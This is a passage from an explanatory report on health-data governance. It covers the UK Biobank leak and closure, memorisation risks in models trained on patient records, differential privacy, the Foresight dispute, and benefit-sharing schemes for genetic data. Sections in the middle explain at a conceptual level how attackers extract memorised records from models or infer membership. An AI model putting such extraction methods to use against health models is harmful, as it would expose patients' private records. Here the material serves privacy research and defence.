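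UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, shortly before Murray told the House of Commons about the leak. The full board had learned of it only two days earlier, a week after the tip. UK Biobank began emailing participants on 28 April and sent the last letters on 7 May, so many people heard the news from the media first. The committee found that this delay upset participants more than anything else. Its nine recommendations include adding the output check, removing old copies, setting up a dedicated security team, telling a board committee about such incidents within 24 hours, and being able to contact every participant on the same day.

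By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it. UK Biobank had contacted about 425,000 people, so roughly one in 2,700 withdrew. It had also received more than 1,700 calls and emails about the incident. Earlier press reports about its sharing of data with researchers in China had led 166 participants to withdraw. The withdrawal numbers are small, but they are a poor measure of trust because withdrawing cannot retrieve a leaked copy.

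The data protection regulator, the ICO, has not announced a decision. UK Biobank reported the leak to it on 17 April, and on 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators contacted the charity about whether a third party had committed an offence. The ICO's head resigned in June, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The Health Research Authority, which appoints the ethics committee that approved UK Biobank, is also investigating. That approval was due for review in April, but the authority had agreed to UK Biobank's request for another six months, according to its *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*.

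On 2 July the government published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It covers how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on applications, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority's summary, *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), highlights secure data environments and controls on international access. The guidance applies only to genomic data, whereas the listings that UK Biobank confirmed contained tables of health and protein data. The guidance would not cover a hospital that shared similar health records but held no genomes.

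### What is open, and what the closure cost

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, with a limit on the size of files they could export. A user could have got around this limit by splitting a table into small pieces. The committee wanted the platform to stay closed until UK Biobank could check exported files.

In the message *UKB-RAP* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, later announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not take out results. Staff would begin checking a limited number of files by hand later in the year, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution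 had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions.

The platform did not reopen in September. According to a mid-November Caixin report, Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a briefing on 16 December and describes the dataset as reopening in stages. UK Biobank has stopped taking applications for new projects and hopes to resume in late 2026. Its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

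The closure interrupted analyses that were still running, and UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers by email. Researchers wrote back about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank waived their storage charges and promised to extend every project by six months, but by 23 October the closure had already lasted six months. An extension would also be of little use to a doctoral student whose grant had run out.

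The closure halted projects that had moved to the safer platform, while those that still had their own downloaded copies could presumably carry on. Nobody has measured how much research was lost. Williams's study of Celera's genes suggests that a temporary restriction can leave a lasting gap in research, though UK Biobank researchers may be able to resume their work on the same questions.

### Were contracts and trust ever enough?

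Rocher and Morley had criticised UK Biobank's safeguards before anyone knew about the listings. Their BMJ editorial, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (2026), happened to come out on 14 April, the day of the tip. They argued that UK Biobank had played down earlier leaks and that individuals were often vulnerable to re-identification. The PHG Foundation, a British health-policy group, makes the underlying point in *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*: once a copy leaves its original setting, the original holder has little power to see or stop what people do with it.

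medConfidential (2026) goes further and says of the data, "It has all leaked." The evidence doesn't support "all". The first seller advertised records on every participant, but UK Biobank saw only samples, and it has never allowed anyone to download whole genome sequences. The critics are on firmer ground about contracts. A contract can make an institution liable, but it couldn't stop an unregistered employee from using a colleague's password.

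Others worry that UK Biobank will now restrict access too much. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on its Access Committee, told the Science Media Centre that unnecessary limits delay discoveries, a harm that people rarely see. This is a good argument against excluding researchers, but not against an output check, since approved users could still work on the data.

Research that doesn't fit on the platform poses a harder problem. Louise Thomas, who develops ways to measure organs from scans at the University of Westminster, says models for this work can take months to build and run, which isn't feasible there. She says the work will stop without exemptions. Thomas has an interest in exemptions, but so do patients who would benefit from better AI for scans. Rocher prefers systems like OpenSAFELY, which run researchers' code without showing them individual records. Such a system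 would probably have prevented the exports, but it would make Thomas's work harder still. One compromise would be to release only the scans a project needs, without the linked diagnoses, to institutions that agree to regular audits.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, propose what they call continuous governance. They argue that data holders should still vet people before granting access, but should then maintain proportionate oversight throughout the data's life cycle, including where the data go after researchers receive them. They also want institutions to take real responsibility alongside technical measures such as activity logs, and to keep participants informed.

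UK Biobank already had some continuing oversight. Institutions had to file annual reports declaring that they were following the rules, and the company running the platform looked for unusual downloads. But the reports relied on the word of whoever signed them, and the company raised its alerts after the files had been downloaded. UK Biobank received archived logs going back to mid-2024 and began reviewing them only after the leak, and the logs may be incomplete. Continuous governance would therefore need staff to read logs as they come in and check accounts that people seem to be lending to others. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* similarly calls for real-time auditing backed by sanctions.

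Sanctions would have to give institutions a reason to control their staff. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved, but the two people whom Second Xiangya and Tongji blamed had never had their own access to lose. A hospital with several UK Biobank projects has much more to lose, and it can discipline anyone who lends out a password.

### Was sharing data with China the problem?

All three confirmed listings led back to Chinese hospitals. UK Biobank had courted Chinese researchers, including at a 2019 meeting in Beijing, and by 2025 one in five successful applications came from China, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The listings cannot show that Chinese researchers are more likely to leak data, even though the chance of all three coming from China would be less than 1% if leaks were equally likely from any approved project. UK Biobank found them by searching a Chinese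 marketplace, where leaks from other countries would be unlikely to turn up.

There have been failures elsewhere too. medConfidential's *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context* reports that UK Biobank said it had sanctioned Yale over an earlier one. Accidental uploads to code-sharing sites can come from any country, and an output check would work the same way everywhere because it inspects the file, not the user's nationality. Inoue and Viberg Johansson likewise attribute the problem to data leaving approved research, not to international collaboration.

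Distance does make a leak harder to investigate. UK Biobank could not verify what the Chinese hospitals told it, and British investigators would probably struggle to prosecute someone in China. UK Biobank needed the Chinese government and Alibaba to get the listings removed, which they did within days of its asking the British government for help. It knew about the listings only because of a tip that probably came from a researcher in China.

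## Do the rules cover AI models trained on the data?

Most rules on health data govern copies of records. Training an AI model on the records also produces a file of weights, the numbers the model learns. These weights can retain parts of the records in a form that output checks are bad at detecting, and a researcher may still have the model after deleting the data. Data holders have only recently begun to decide whether the rules for the data also apply to the model.

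### How a model remembers a patient

A model trained on hospital records may learn by predicting each entry from the earlier ones and adjusting its weights to make the correct entry more likely. For most patients, these adjustments capture general patterns, such as that people with diabetes often have eye examinations. A patient with a very unusual combination of illnesses fits no pattern, so the model can predict that record well only by storing something about it, which is called memorisation. Memorisation is most likely for patients with unusual records, who are also the easiest to recognise, and for patients whose records appear more than once in the training data, as they often do in merged collections.

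An attacker can try to extract a memorised record by giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest. Membership inference aims only to find out whether a person was in the training data, and it requires the attacker to have much of that person's record already. The attacker compares how well the model predicts that record with how well it predicts the records of similar people who were not in the data. Homer and colleagues made the same kind of inference from a study's published averages.

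How much this matters depends on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose an attack flags 60% of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 10,000 of a city's million residents are in the data, running the attack on every resident would flag 6,000 participants and 49,500 other people, so only about one flag in nine would be right. But an employer who already thinks a job applicant is 50% likely to have attended the clinic would be 92% sure if the attack flagged the applicant.

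### What tests on hospital records found

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston hospital database, so they knew exactly whose records were in the training data. They then simulated an outsider who could only prompt the model.

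The main difficulty was telling whether a model had memorized a patient's record or made a sound medical inference. For example, a model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. If the patient instead has high blood pressure and a sore knee, the model should not flag it just because that patient's record, which mentions tuberculosis, was in its training data.

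In the most informative test, the team gave the model part of a patient's record after removing any codes directly related to a sensitive condition. They sampled many continuations and counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of them. Given only basic details such as age and sex, the model predicted none of the sensitive diagnoses. Given the first 10 or 20 codes, it flagged at most 2.4% of the patients who had one. With 50 codes, it flagged 1.8% of patients with a sensitive infectious disease, 8.4% of those with a substance-abuse diagnosis and 11.4% of those with a mental health diagnosis. These flags were correct 41%, 58% and 72% of the time, respectively, compared with the 5% to 7% of all patients who had a diagnosis in each category.

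Some of the flags were sound inferences, so these percentages are not memorisation rates. One patient had a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which is common in people with HIV, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. But a doctor might also wonder about alcohol in a middle-aged patient who keeps falling. To find out whether the model had memorised this patient's record, someone would have to train a second model without it and see whether that model made the same prediction.

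Another test compared the model's continuations with what actually happened to about 3,000 patients. The continuations matched more closely when the researchers supplied more of a patient's record, but the best matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

These results are fairly reassuring about one model from one hospital. An attacker who can supply 50 entries from somebody's hospital record already has part of it, though an insurer or a hospital employee might well be in that position. The tests also assume that the attacker can only send prompts. Anyone who downloads the weights can examine them directly and try as often as they like, so passing these tests is weaker evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

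### A guarantee and its price

Testing can show that a model leaks, but it cannot show that a model never will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, because the developer caps how far any one patient's record can change the weights and adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. The guarantee compares a model trained with a given patient's record to one trained without it:

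P(result | patient included) ≤ e^ε × P(result | patient left out) + δ

A result is anything an attacker might observe about the model, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The same inequality must hold with the two cases swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about whether the patient was in the data. If ε is 1, an attacker who starts with an even chance of being right can use the model to raise that chance to at most about 73%. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

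Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. A model trained with it can still learn that smokers get more lung cancer, and anyone can use that to infer that a neighbour who smokes is at higher risk. Differential privacy also would not have met the Havasupai's objections.

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) measures how much accuracy models lose when they are trained with differential privacy. The models were trained to find abnormalities in 193,311 chest X-rays. Their average score was 0.90 without differential privacy and 0.87 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

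That loss looks small, but ε was 7.89, which in theory lets an attacker go from 50% to 99.96% confidence that a patient was in the training data. Real attacks usually fall far short of that bound, so the noise probably still protected patients, but the formal guarantee is very weak. A stricter ε would have reduced accuracy further. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also saw signs that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and some groups of patients. Small datasets generally lose the most accuracy because the noise has to hide each patient among fewer people, so differential privacy is hardest to use for rare diseases, where patients most need it.

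### What holders let researchers keep

NIH treats generative AI models trained on controlled-access genomic data much as it treats the data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, March 2025) classes these models, including their weights, as derivatives of the data. Approved users may continue developing them if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. Entering controlled data into a public chatbot also breaks NIH's terms.

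This protects participants, but it makes the research hard to check. A team can publish a paper about its model but cannot give the model to a sceptical reader who lacks NIH's approval. NIH intended the rule to last only until it had fuller guidance, and in May 2025 its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how to prevent leaks while still allowing innovation. The March notice also covers only generative models, although membership inference can work on a model that sorts tumours into types.

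PhysioNet is more permissive. It asks people who train models on MIMIC's patient records to treat the models as sensitive and share them only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. Anyone who has taken the course and signed the agreement can then download the model. PhysioNet's conditions for outside AI services address a related problem, which is that a chatbot company could train on pasted notes and produce a model containing MIMIC data without PhysioNet's approval.

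UK Biobank was still working out whether its rules cover AI models trained on its data when its Oversight Committee reported in June 2026. The committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. It asked for a faster review of this risk and named differential privacy among the protections that outside researchers should assess. Any new rule will come too late for models already in use, such as the heart-scan tool trained on UK Biobank data, because they would be hard to recall.

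In Europe the answer depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, and that regulators should judge this case by case. Because the European Health Data Space lets users take out only anonymous results, the Danish start-up in the earlier example would probably have to show that its breast cancer model meets this standard before selling it to hospitals.

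### Foresight

The best-known dispute over a model trained on national health records, Foresight, has been more about permission than leaks. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers from King's College London, University College London and their partners tried an earlier version in two London hospital trusts, then announced a national version on 7 May 2025 (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

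The announcement said 57 million people were covered, but *Foresight-SDE*, a presentation by the developers, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, or about 250 per patient. The team built the model on Meta's open model Llama 2, but Meta had no access to the records, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025). The developers wanted to forecast demand for care, find groups of patients at high risk, and simulate clinical trials.

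They argued that everyone's records were needed because a model can only help patients like those it has learned from. National data, they said in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, would represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. The data and the model would both stay inside NHS England's secure environment, and Luc Rocher, later a critic of UK Biobank's safeguards, welcomed these controls. Real World Data Science (2025) adds that more than 80 large health models existed by 2023, so the NHS might one day find it cheaper to buy one than to train its own. A bought model would have learned mainly from other countries' patients, and medical AI often does worse outside the place where it was developed.

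The legal basis was narrower than these ambitions, because the NHS began collecting family doctors' records from across England in 2020 for work on COVID-19 only. One approved user was a centre within Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity that is separate from the new Health Data Research Service. The centre ran a broad project on COVID-19 and heart disease, and its own board approved smaller projects within it, including Foresight. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* noted at the time that the pilot was restricted to COVID-19 research.

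The doctors whose records had gone into the model did not know about it. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the data protection regulator, the ICO. NHS England paused the project, and its data protection officer began a review. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported the pause on 4 June, four weeks after the announcement.

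A month later the privacy campaigners at medConfidential complained to the ICO. Their *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argued that the project had bypassed the independent advisers and doctors' representatives who were supposed to review uses of family doctors' records. The campaigners found no sign of the project in the advisers' minutes before the controversy. NHS England also stopped HDR UK from approving its own projects and sent those still pending to the advisers, who at first did not support most of them. This is good evidence that the two routes applied different standards, though it doesn't show what the advisers would have said about Foresight.

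medConfidential also disputed the assurance that the data were safe because researchers could not see names. British Heart Foundation, which supported the work, had called the data "anonymous". But the records kept the dates of events, and medConfidential pointed out that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children almost certainly identify her. An NHS England director conceded to journalists that nobody could be completely certain a person would not be recognisable in data this rich, according to ZME Science. The same report explains that people who had opted out of sharing their family doctor's records were left out, but that this did not cover their hospital and vaccination records. Nor can developers simply delete one person from a trained model. They would have to train it again without that person.

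The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through the campaigners. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The developers reported in an August 2026 preprint, which medConfidential quotes, that they had trained the model on the full dataset and done a first evaluation, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before they lost access. The project remains paused.

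medConfidential concludes that the claims made for Foresight in 2025 had no evidence behind them. That is partly unfair, since most of the announcement was about what the model could do one day, and the pause itself has kept the results inside. But NHS England's own case study went further and described the model as demonstrating significant potential benefits, which nobody outside the project has been able to check.

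Foresight also shows a weakness in limiting data to one purpose. A table of COVID-19 admissions is of little use for studying anything else, but a model trained on whole medical histories to predict those admissions also learns about heart attacks, which the developers hoped to predict too. Limiting such a model to its original purpose means controlling every question people put to it. A 2026 legal direction lets researchers use the family doctors' data for work beyond COVID-19, so a similar project might now have a firmer basis. The direction does not make Foresight consistent with what the NHS told patients in 2020.

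### Synthetic patients

Some researchers hope to avoid these disputes by sharing synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) describes a model trained on the histories of 3.7 million people. Its developers used its artificial records to build simple prediction tools for five tasks, such as whether a patient with heart failure would return to hospital. These tools performed as well as or better than tools built from real records.

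This shows that the synthetic records were useful, but it doesn't show that they were private. A generator that copied its training data word for word would pass the same test. Synthetic records are the output of a trained model, so they can contain anything the model has memorised.

A holder can test for copying by setting aside some real patients' records before training the generator, then checking whether each synthetic record is closer to a training record or to one that was set aside. If the two groups are the same size and the generator isn't copying, about half the synthetic records should be closer to each group. If 80% are closer to the training records, the generator is probably reproducing them. This test finds widespread copying but can miss a handful of rare patients, who are most at risk. Training the generator with differential privacy is safer because the privacy guarantee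 covers everything it produces, however many records it generates.

Rare patients also limit the uses of synthetic data. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that uncommon codes appeared less often in their model's output than in the real data. Synthetic records with that flaw would leave out many of the unusual cases that researchers pool data to find. Synthetic data work better for writing and testing code, as OpenSAFELY's users do with made-up records.

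### Keep, test or release

The safest choice is to keep a model's weights in the secure research environment, as the NHS has done with Foresight. medConfidential argues that researchers lose little by this, because they can test a model where they built it and take out the new knowledge. Its example is the finding, from a British COVID-19 trial, that the drug dexamethasone helped certain patients, which can be stated in a sentence and used by doctors everywhere. But a written finding can't replace a model that reads mammograms, because its ability to read them is in the weights. If the weights stayed in the secure environment, hospitals could use the model only by sending their scans there.

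Model weights, like data, are non-rival, but if the holder keeps them private, others can use the model only as a service, which costs money to run and which the holder can refuse to anyone. The dexamethasone finding, by contrast, was a global public good as soon as it was published.

Releasing the model's weights after testing would widen access, but the holder would have to test the model against attacks that use the weights, and could not recall it if someone later found a better attack. Giving the model only to people who sign an agreement, as PhysioNet does, would reduce the risk somewhat.

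Releasing a model freely comes closest to the economists' definition of a public good, because nobody can then stop others from using it. This suits models trained on data that are already open, such as protein structures. When a model is trained on hospital records, the participants bear the risk of a release that benefits everyone.

A single rule for all models would be too strict for some and too lax for others, because the risk depends on both what a model produces and whose data it was trained on. A tool that outlines the chambers of a heart returns a shape, so a holder could reasonably release it after testing, preferably if it was trained with some differential privacy. Foresight is designed to generate plausible medical histories, which makes it much easier to extract training data from it. A model like that should stay inside the repository, but the holder should let independent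 researchers bring in their own patients' data to test it. Otherwise outsiders could not check the claims made about it, just as they cannot check Apple's.

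## Who should benefit, and how?

A company that trains a model on patients' records may earn a lot while the patients get only the hope of better care in return. Benefit sharing means returning part of the gains from research to the people, communities or countries that supplied the data. Scientists, companies and governments have tried it with genes, cells and viruses for more than 25 years, and it has raised the most money where users had to agree to share benefits before they got access.

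### Why anyone would be owed a return

The usual argument is that companies that use a repository owe something to the people whose data are in it, because those people bear a risk, the companies profit from the data, and anyone who profits from a risk that others bear owes them something in return.

Most of UK Biobank's participants will probably never be harmed by a leak, but someone with a recognisable record could lose a job over one. People whose records were included by law, without their consent, seem to have a stronger claim to benefit than volunteers, who accepted the risk, often because they wanted to help others.

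Profit is less certain, since most academic projects make none and most experimental drugs fail. But companies pay for health data when they have to, as GSK did with 23andMe.

People disagree most about whether fairness requires giving patients a return. One objection is that no single record is worth much. Suppose a company made a profit of £100 million a year from a model like Foresight, which learned from 51 million patients, and gave them 3% of it. Each patient would get about 6p a year, less than the cost of sending it. This is a good argument against paying individuals, but the company could still owe something, because the records together were worth a great deal. It suggests that the return should go to a group, such as the patients of a hospital or the users of a national health service.

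Another objection is that payments slow research down. The growth in research after Landsat's price cut gives this some support. Asking for a share of later profits should deter fewer people than charging a fee in advance, because failed projects would owe nothing. But lawyers would still have to negotiate the share, and a company that dislikes the terms can look for data in a country that asks for less.

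The argument that better medicine is itself the return works well for a British patient whose NHS doctor later prescribes the new drug, but badly for people who cannot get it. Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026) argue in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* that health AI takes data from poorer countries much as colonial powers took rubber and gold. Their main example is a group of clinics in Nairobi, where an AI assistant cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% over nearly 40,000 patient visits. They object that the data went to OpenAI to train models in which Kenya has no share.

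This example also supports the other side, since the patients got better care immediately. The claim about training is doubtful because OpenAI's standard terms for business customers rule it out unless the customer agrees. But Kakraba and colleagues are right that the clinics own nothing. The clinics would lose the assistant if OpenAI raised its price or withdrew the model.

Apart from fairness, a practical reason to share benefits is that suppliers who see no return may stop supplying, as Indonesia did with its flu viruses.

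### A share of the profits

In April 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international society of geneticists, recommended that companies give 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. The committee, chaired by Bartha Knoppers, who later helped found the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, wanted whole communities to benefit, including people who had not taken part in the research. It did not propose paying participants according to their contributions, but said they should at least hear about the general results.

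The committee had no power to collect the money, and the recommended rate never became standard practice. Some companies made their own commitments. When the Swiss drug company Roche signed a research deal with deCODE in 1998, it promised to give Icelanders any resulting medicines for free, but none appears to have reached them.

Several British NHS trusts instead gave de-identified records to Sensyne Health, an AI company, in return for shares and a cut of future royalties. Sensyne almost ran out of money in early 2022, and its shares had lost nearly all their value by the time it left the stock market. A trust that had charged a modest fee would have done better. Taking a share of profits makes the data supplier an investor in a risky business, and most hospitals are not equipped to judge the risk.

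### A head start for those who pay

UK Biobank gave companies early access to data in exchange for funding, instead of asking them for a share of their profits. Sequencing the whole genomes of its 500,000 participants cost about £200 million. The British government and Wellcome paid half, and four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid the rest. The four companies could use the sequences nine months before other approved researchers. Groups of companies had similar deals for sequencing the parts of the genome that code for proteins, and for measuring proteins in participants' blood.

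UK Biobank released the full set of genomes in November 2023, as promised under this arrangement. University researchers had to wait for them, although public and charitable money had paid for half the work. Celera's restrictions seem to have done lasting damage, but they ran for up to two years, and nobody could be sure when the public project would reach a particular gene. A nine-month wait with a known end date should do less harm. Without the companies, UK Biobank would have had to find another £100 million or sequence fewer people.

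The deal gave participants no benefit beyond what other Britons received. The companies gave data back to science in general. A company that gets early access to existing records without adding to them gives nothing back.

### Laboratories and skills

The Human Heredity and Health in Africa programme (H3Africa) shared benefits in the form of skills and equipment. NIH and Wellcome launched it in 2010 with the African Society of Human Genetics and spent more than $150 million on it over about a decade. Foreign teams had often collected blood in Africa, analysed it at home and published the results with an African colleague among the authors. H3Africa gave its grants directly to African institutions, so African scientists chose the questions and led the papers. It also gave them more time than NIH usually allowed to publish on their data before outsiders could.

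Kakraba and colleagues describe the programme's regional sample stores in West, East and South Africa, where African scientists led the committees that governed the data. They would like AI projects to be set up the same way. The programme also produced research that had been missing. In one study, researchers sequenced 426 people from 50 ethnolinguistic groups and found more than three million previously unrecorded genetic variants.

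Building capacity avoids having to value each person's contribution, and trained scientists remain useful whatever happens to a particular drug. But the benefits go first to researchers, and someone who gave blood in a rural clinic may notice no difference. The benefits also depend on funders. The H3Africa grants ended in 2022, and the African institutions have had to look elsewhere for money to keep their freezers and data centres running. Kaul and colleagues warn that a poor country can end up worse off for helping to produce a global public good. That warning applies here because the samples need looking after long after the grant ends.

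### Settling afterwards

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking her. She died that year. Her cells were the first human cells to keep dividing indefinitely in a laboratory, and scientists have used these HeLa cells ever since, including to develop the polio vaccine. Companies sold the cells for decades while some of her descendants could not afford health insurance.

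In 2021, Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells products made with HeLa cells. It argued that the company was unjustly enriched by continuing to profit from the cells after their origin was widely known. The two sides settled in August 2023, and the estate has since sued other companies. Because the terms are confidential, other families can learn little from the settlement about what they might be owed. It also set no legal precedent, because no judge ruled on the claim. In an earlier case, John Moore's doctor had patented cells taken from Moore's spleen. The Supreme Court of California held in 1990 that Moore did not own the cells after they left his body, but that he could sue the doctor for not telling him about the commercial plans.

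The Lacks family also won a say over the data. After German scientists published the HeLa genome in 2013 without asking the family, NIH agreed to put the sequence in dbGaP under controlled access, and two family members joined the group that reviews applications to use it. The group only advises NIH, but it gives the family more say than other dbGaP participants have.

### A levy on users

The most ambitious attempt to make companies pay is the Cali Fund, which governments agreed to create at a UN biodiversity summit in Colombia in 2024. It covers genetic sequences from animals, plants and microbes, which anyone can download from public databases. The underlying treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, excludes human genes, so the fund does not cover patients' records. But its designers faced a problem that also arises with medical AI. A company may use millions of sequences to make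 one product, and nobody can say what each was worth.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's decision sets a flat rate for companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data, which should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The rate applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Mongabay (2024), an environmental news service, calculates that Moderna would have paid $30 million on $30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales.

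Both rates produce the same payment for a company with a 10% profit margin. A company with a higher margin pays less if it chooses revenue, and one that makes a loss owes nothing if it chooses profits. A list of sectors presented by the CBD Secretariat (2024), which administers the treaty, includes drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology and services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". Google DeepMind used public collections of protein sequences to build AlphaFold, so it seems to fit that description.

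Payments to the UN biodiversity fund are voluntary, and few companies have made one. The fund's designers had mentioned raising $1 billion a year. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records a single deposit of $1,000 by the end of 2025 and no spending on nature. By 20 October 2026, after 20 months, the fund had received $7,085 from three companies, and two more had pledged $3,571, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

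Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French policy institute, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. This is the free riding that Musgrave described, and no country has yet passed a law to discourage it. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they want proof that paying into it will satisfy national laws, so that they don't pay twice.

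Some of the drug industry wants to change the fund's terms. For *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, Sherrington and Healy (2026) obtained the objections that the industry's international federation submitted. The federation called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose how much to pay. It also told AFP that the fund relies on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. That could be true of some drugs, and a flat rate does charge a company that used one sequence as much as a company of the same size that used a million. But companies can already pay as little as they like, so the rate alone cannot explain why they pay almost nothing.

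Half of the fund's money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, who have so far received none. The fund was still nearly empty when governments met again in Armenia in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

### Indonesia and the influenza framework

Drug companies pay for access to flu viruses because of a dispute that began in Indonesia. For decades, countries had sent flu virus samples to a network of WHO-run laboratories, which used them to track the virus and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. Indonesia was among the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford in a pandemic.

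By most accounts, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples in early 2007, though Falcão dates the refusal to 2006. Indonesia said that under the biodiversity convention, viruses found on its territory belonged to it. Critics replied that it was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. Withholding the samples was dangerous, but Indonesia had sent samples for years without getting any promise of vaccines, and it got one only after it stopped.

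Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires a company that wants virus samples from the WHO's network to sign a contract. A vaccine maker can promise to give the WHO part of its output in a pandemic or to sell it at an affordable price. These contracts should give the WHO about a tenth of the world's pandemic flu vaccine as companies make it. Companies that use the network also pay towards its work. Together they originally paid $28 million a year, half the network's running costs.

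The annual payments have arrived, and the WHO has spent most of them on laboratories and planning in poorer countries. The vaccine promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, and governments of countries with vaccine factories might block exports. Still, the promises are in place before the next pandemic, whereas in the 2009 pandemic donated vaccine reached many poor countries only after infections had peaked.

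The framework raises thousands of times more in a year than the Cali Fund has raised in total. It involves few companies, and they need something that the WHO's laboratories control. Its contracts apply to physical samples, which is a weakness because a company can now build a flu virus from its published genetic sequence without asking for a sample.

### GISAID

Scientists in poorer countries were reluctant to put flu sequences in fully open databases, where anyone could download them anonymously and publish first. GISAID, which opened in 2008, offered them more protection. Its users must identify themselves, share the data only with other registered users, credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, and try to involve those laboratories in the research. These terms resemble the HapMap licence and the Fort Lauderdale courtesy, except that GISAID can close the account of anyone who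 breaks them.

Laboratories trusted GISAID's terms enough to share more than 15 million coronavirus sequences through it during the COVID-19 pandemic. GISAID does not promise vaccines or money, so contributors mainly received credit in return. Credit did not help South Africa and Botswana in 2021, when other governments responded to the variant they had found by banning flights from southern Africa.

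GISAID's weak point is its own governance. In 2023 the journal Science reported that its founder, Peter Bogner, had used an invented identity in dealings with scientists, and that it was unclear who oversaw the organisation. Researchers complained of losing access without a proper explanation. That March, GISAID suspended the accounts of scientists who had found and analysed Chinese sequences from the Wuhan market linked to the first COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its rule on working with the data's suppliers, but the scientists said they had contacted the Chinese team and offered to collaborate. GISAID later restored their accounts.

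A rule that users must try to collaborate needs someone to judge whether they tried. GISAID was both the judge and a party to the dispute, and the scientists could not appeal to an independent body. UK Biobank's inquiry into its own leak had a similar weakness.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Governments tried to extend the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO member states adopted on 20 May 2025. Article 12 sets up a system for sharing both samples and sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, with at least half of that share donated. But governments left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before any country can sign the treaty. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

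Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, urged them to finish it.

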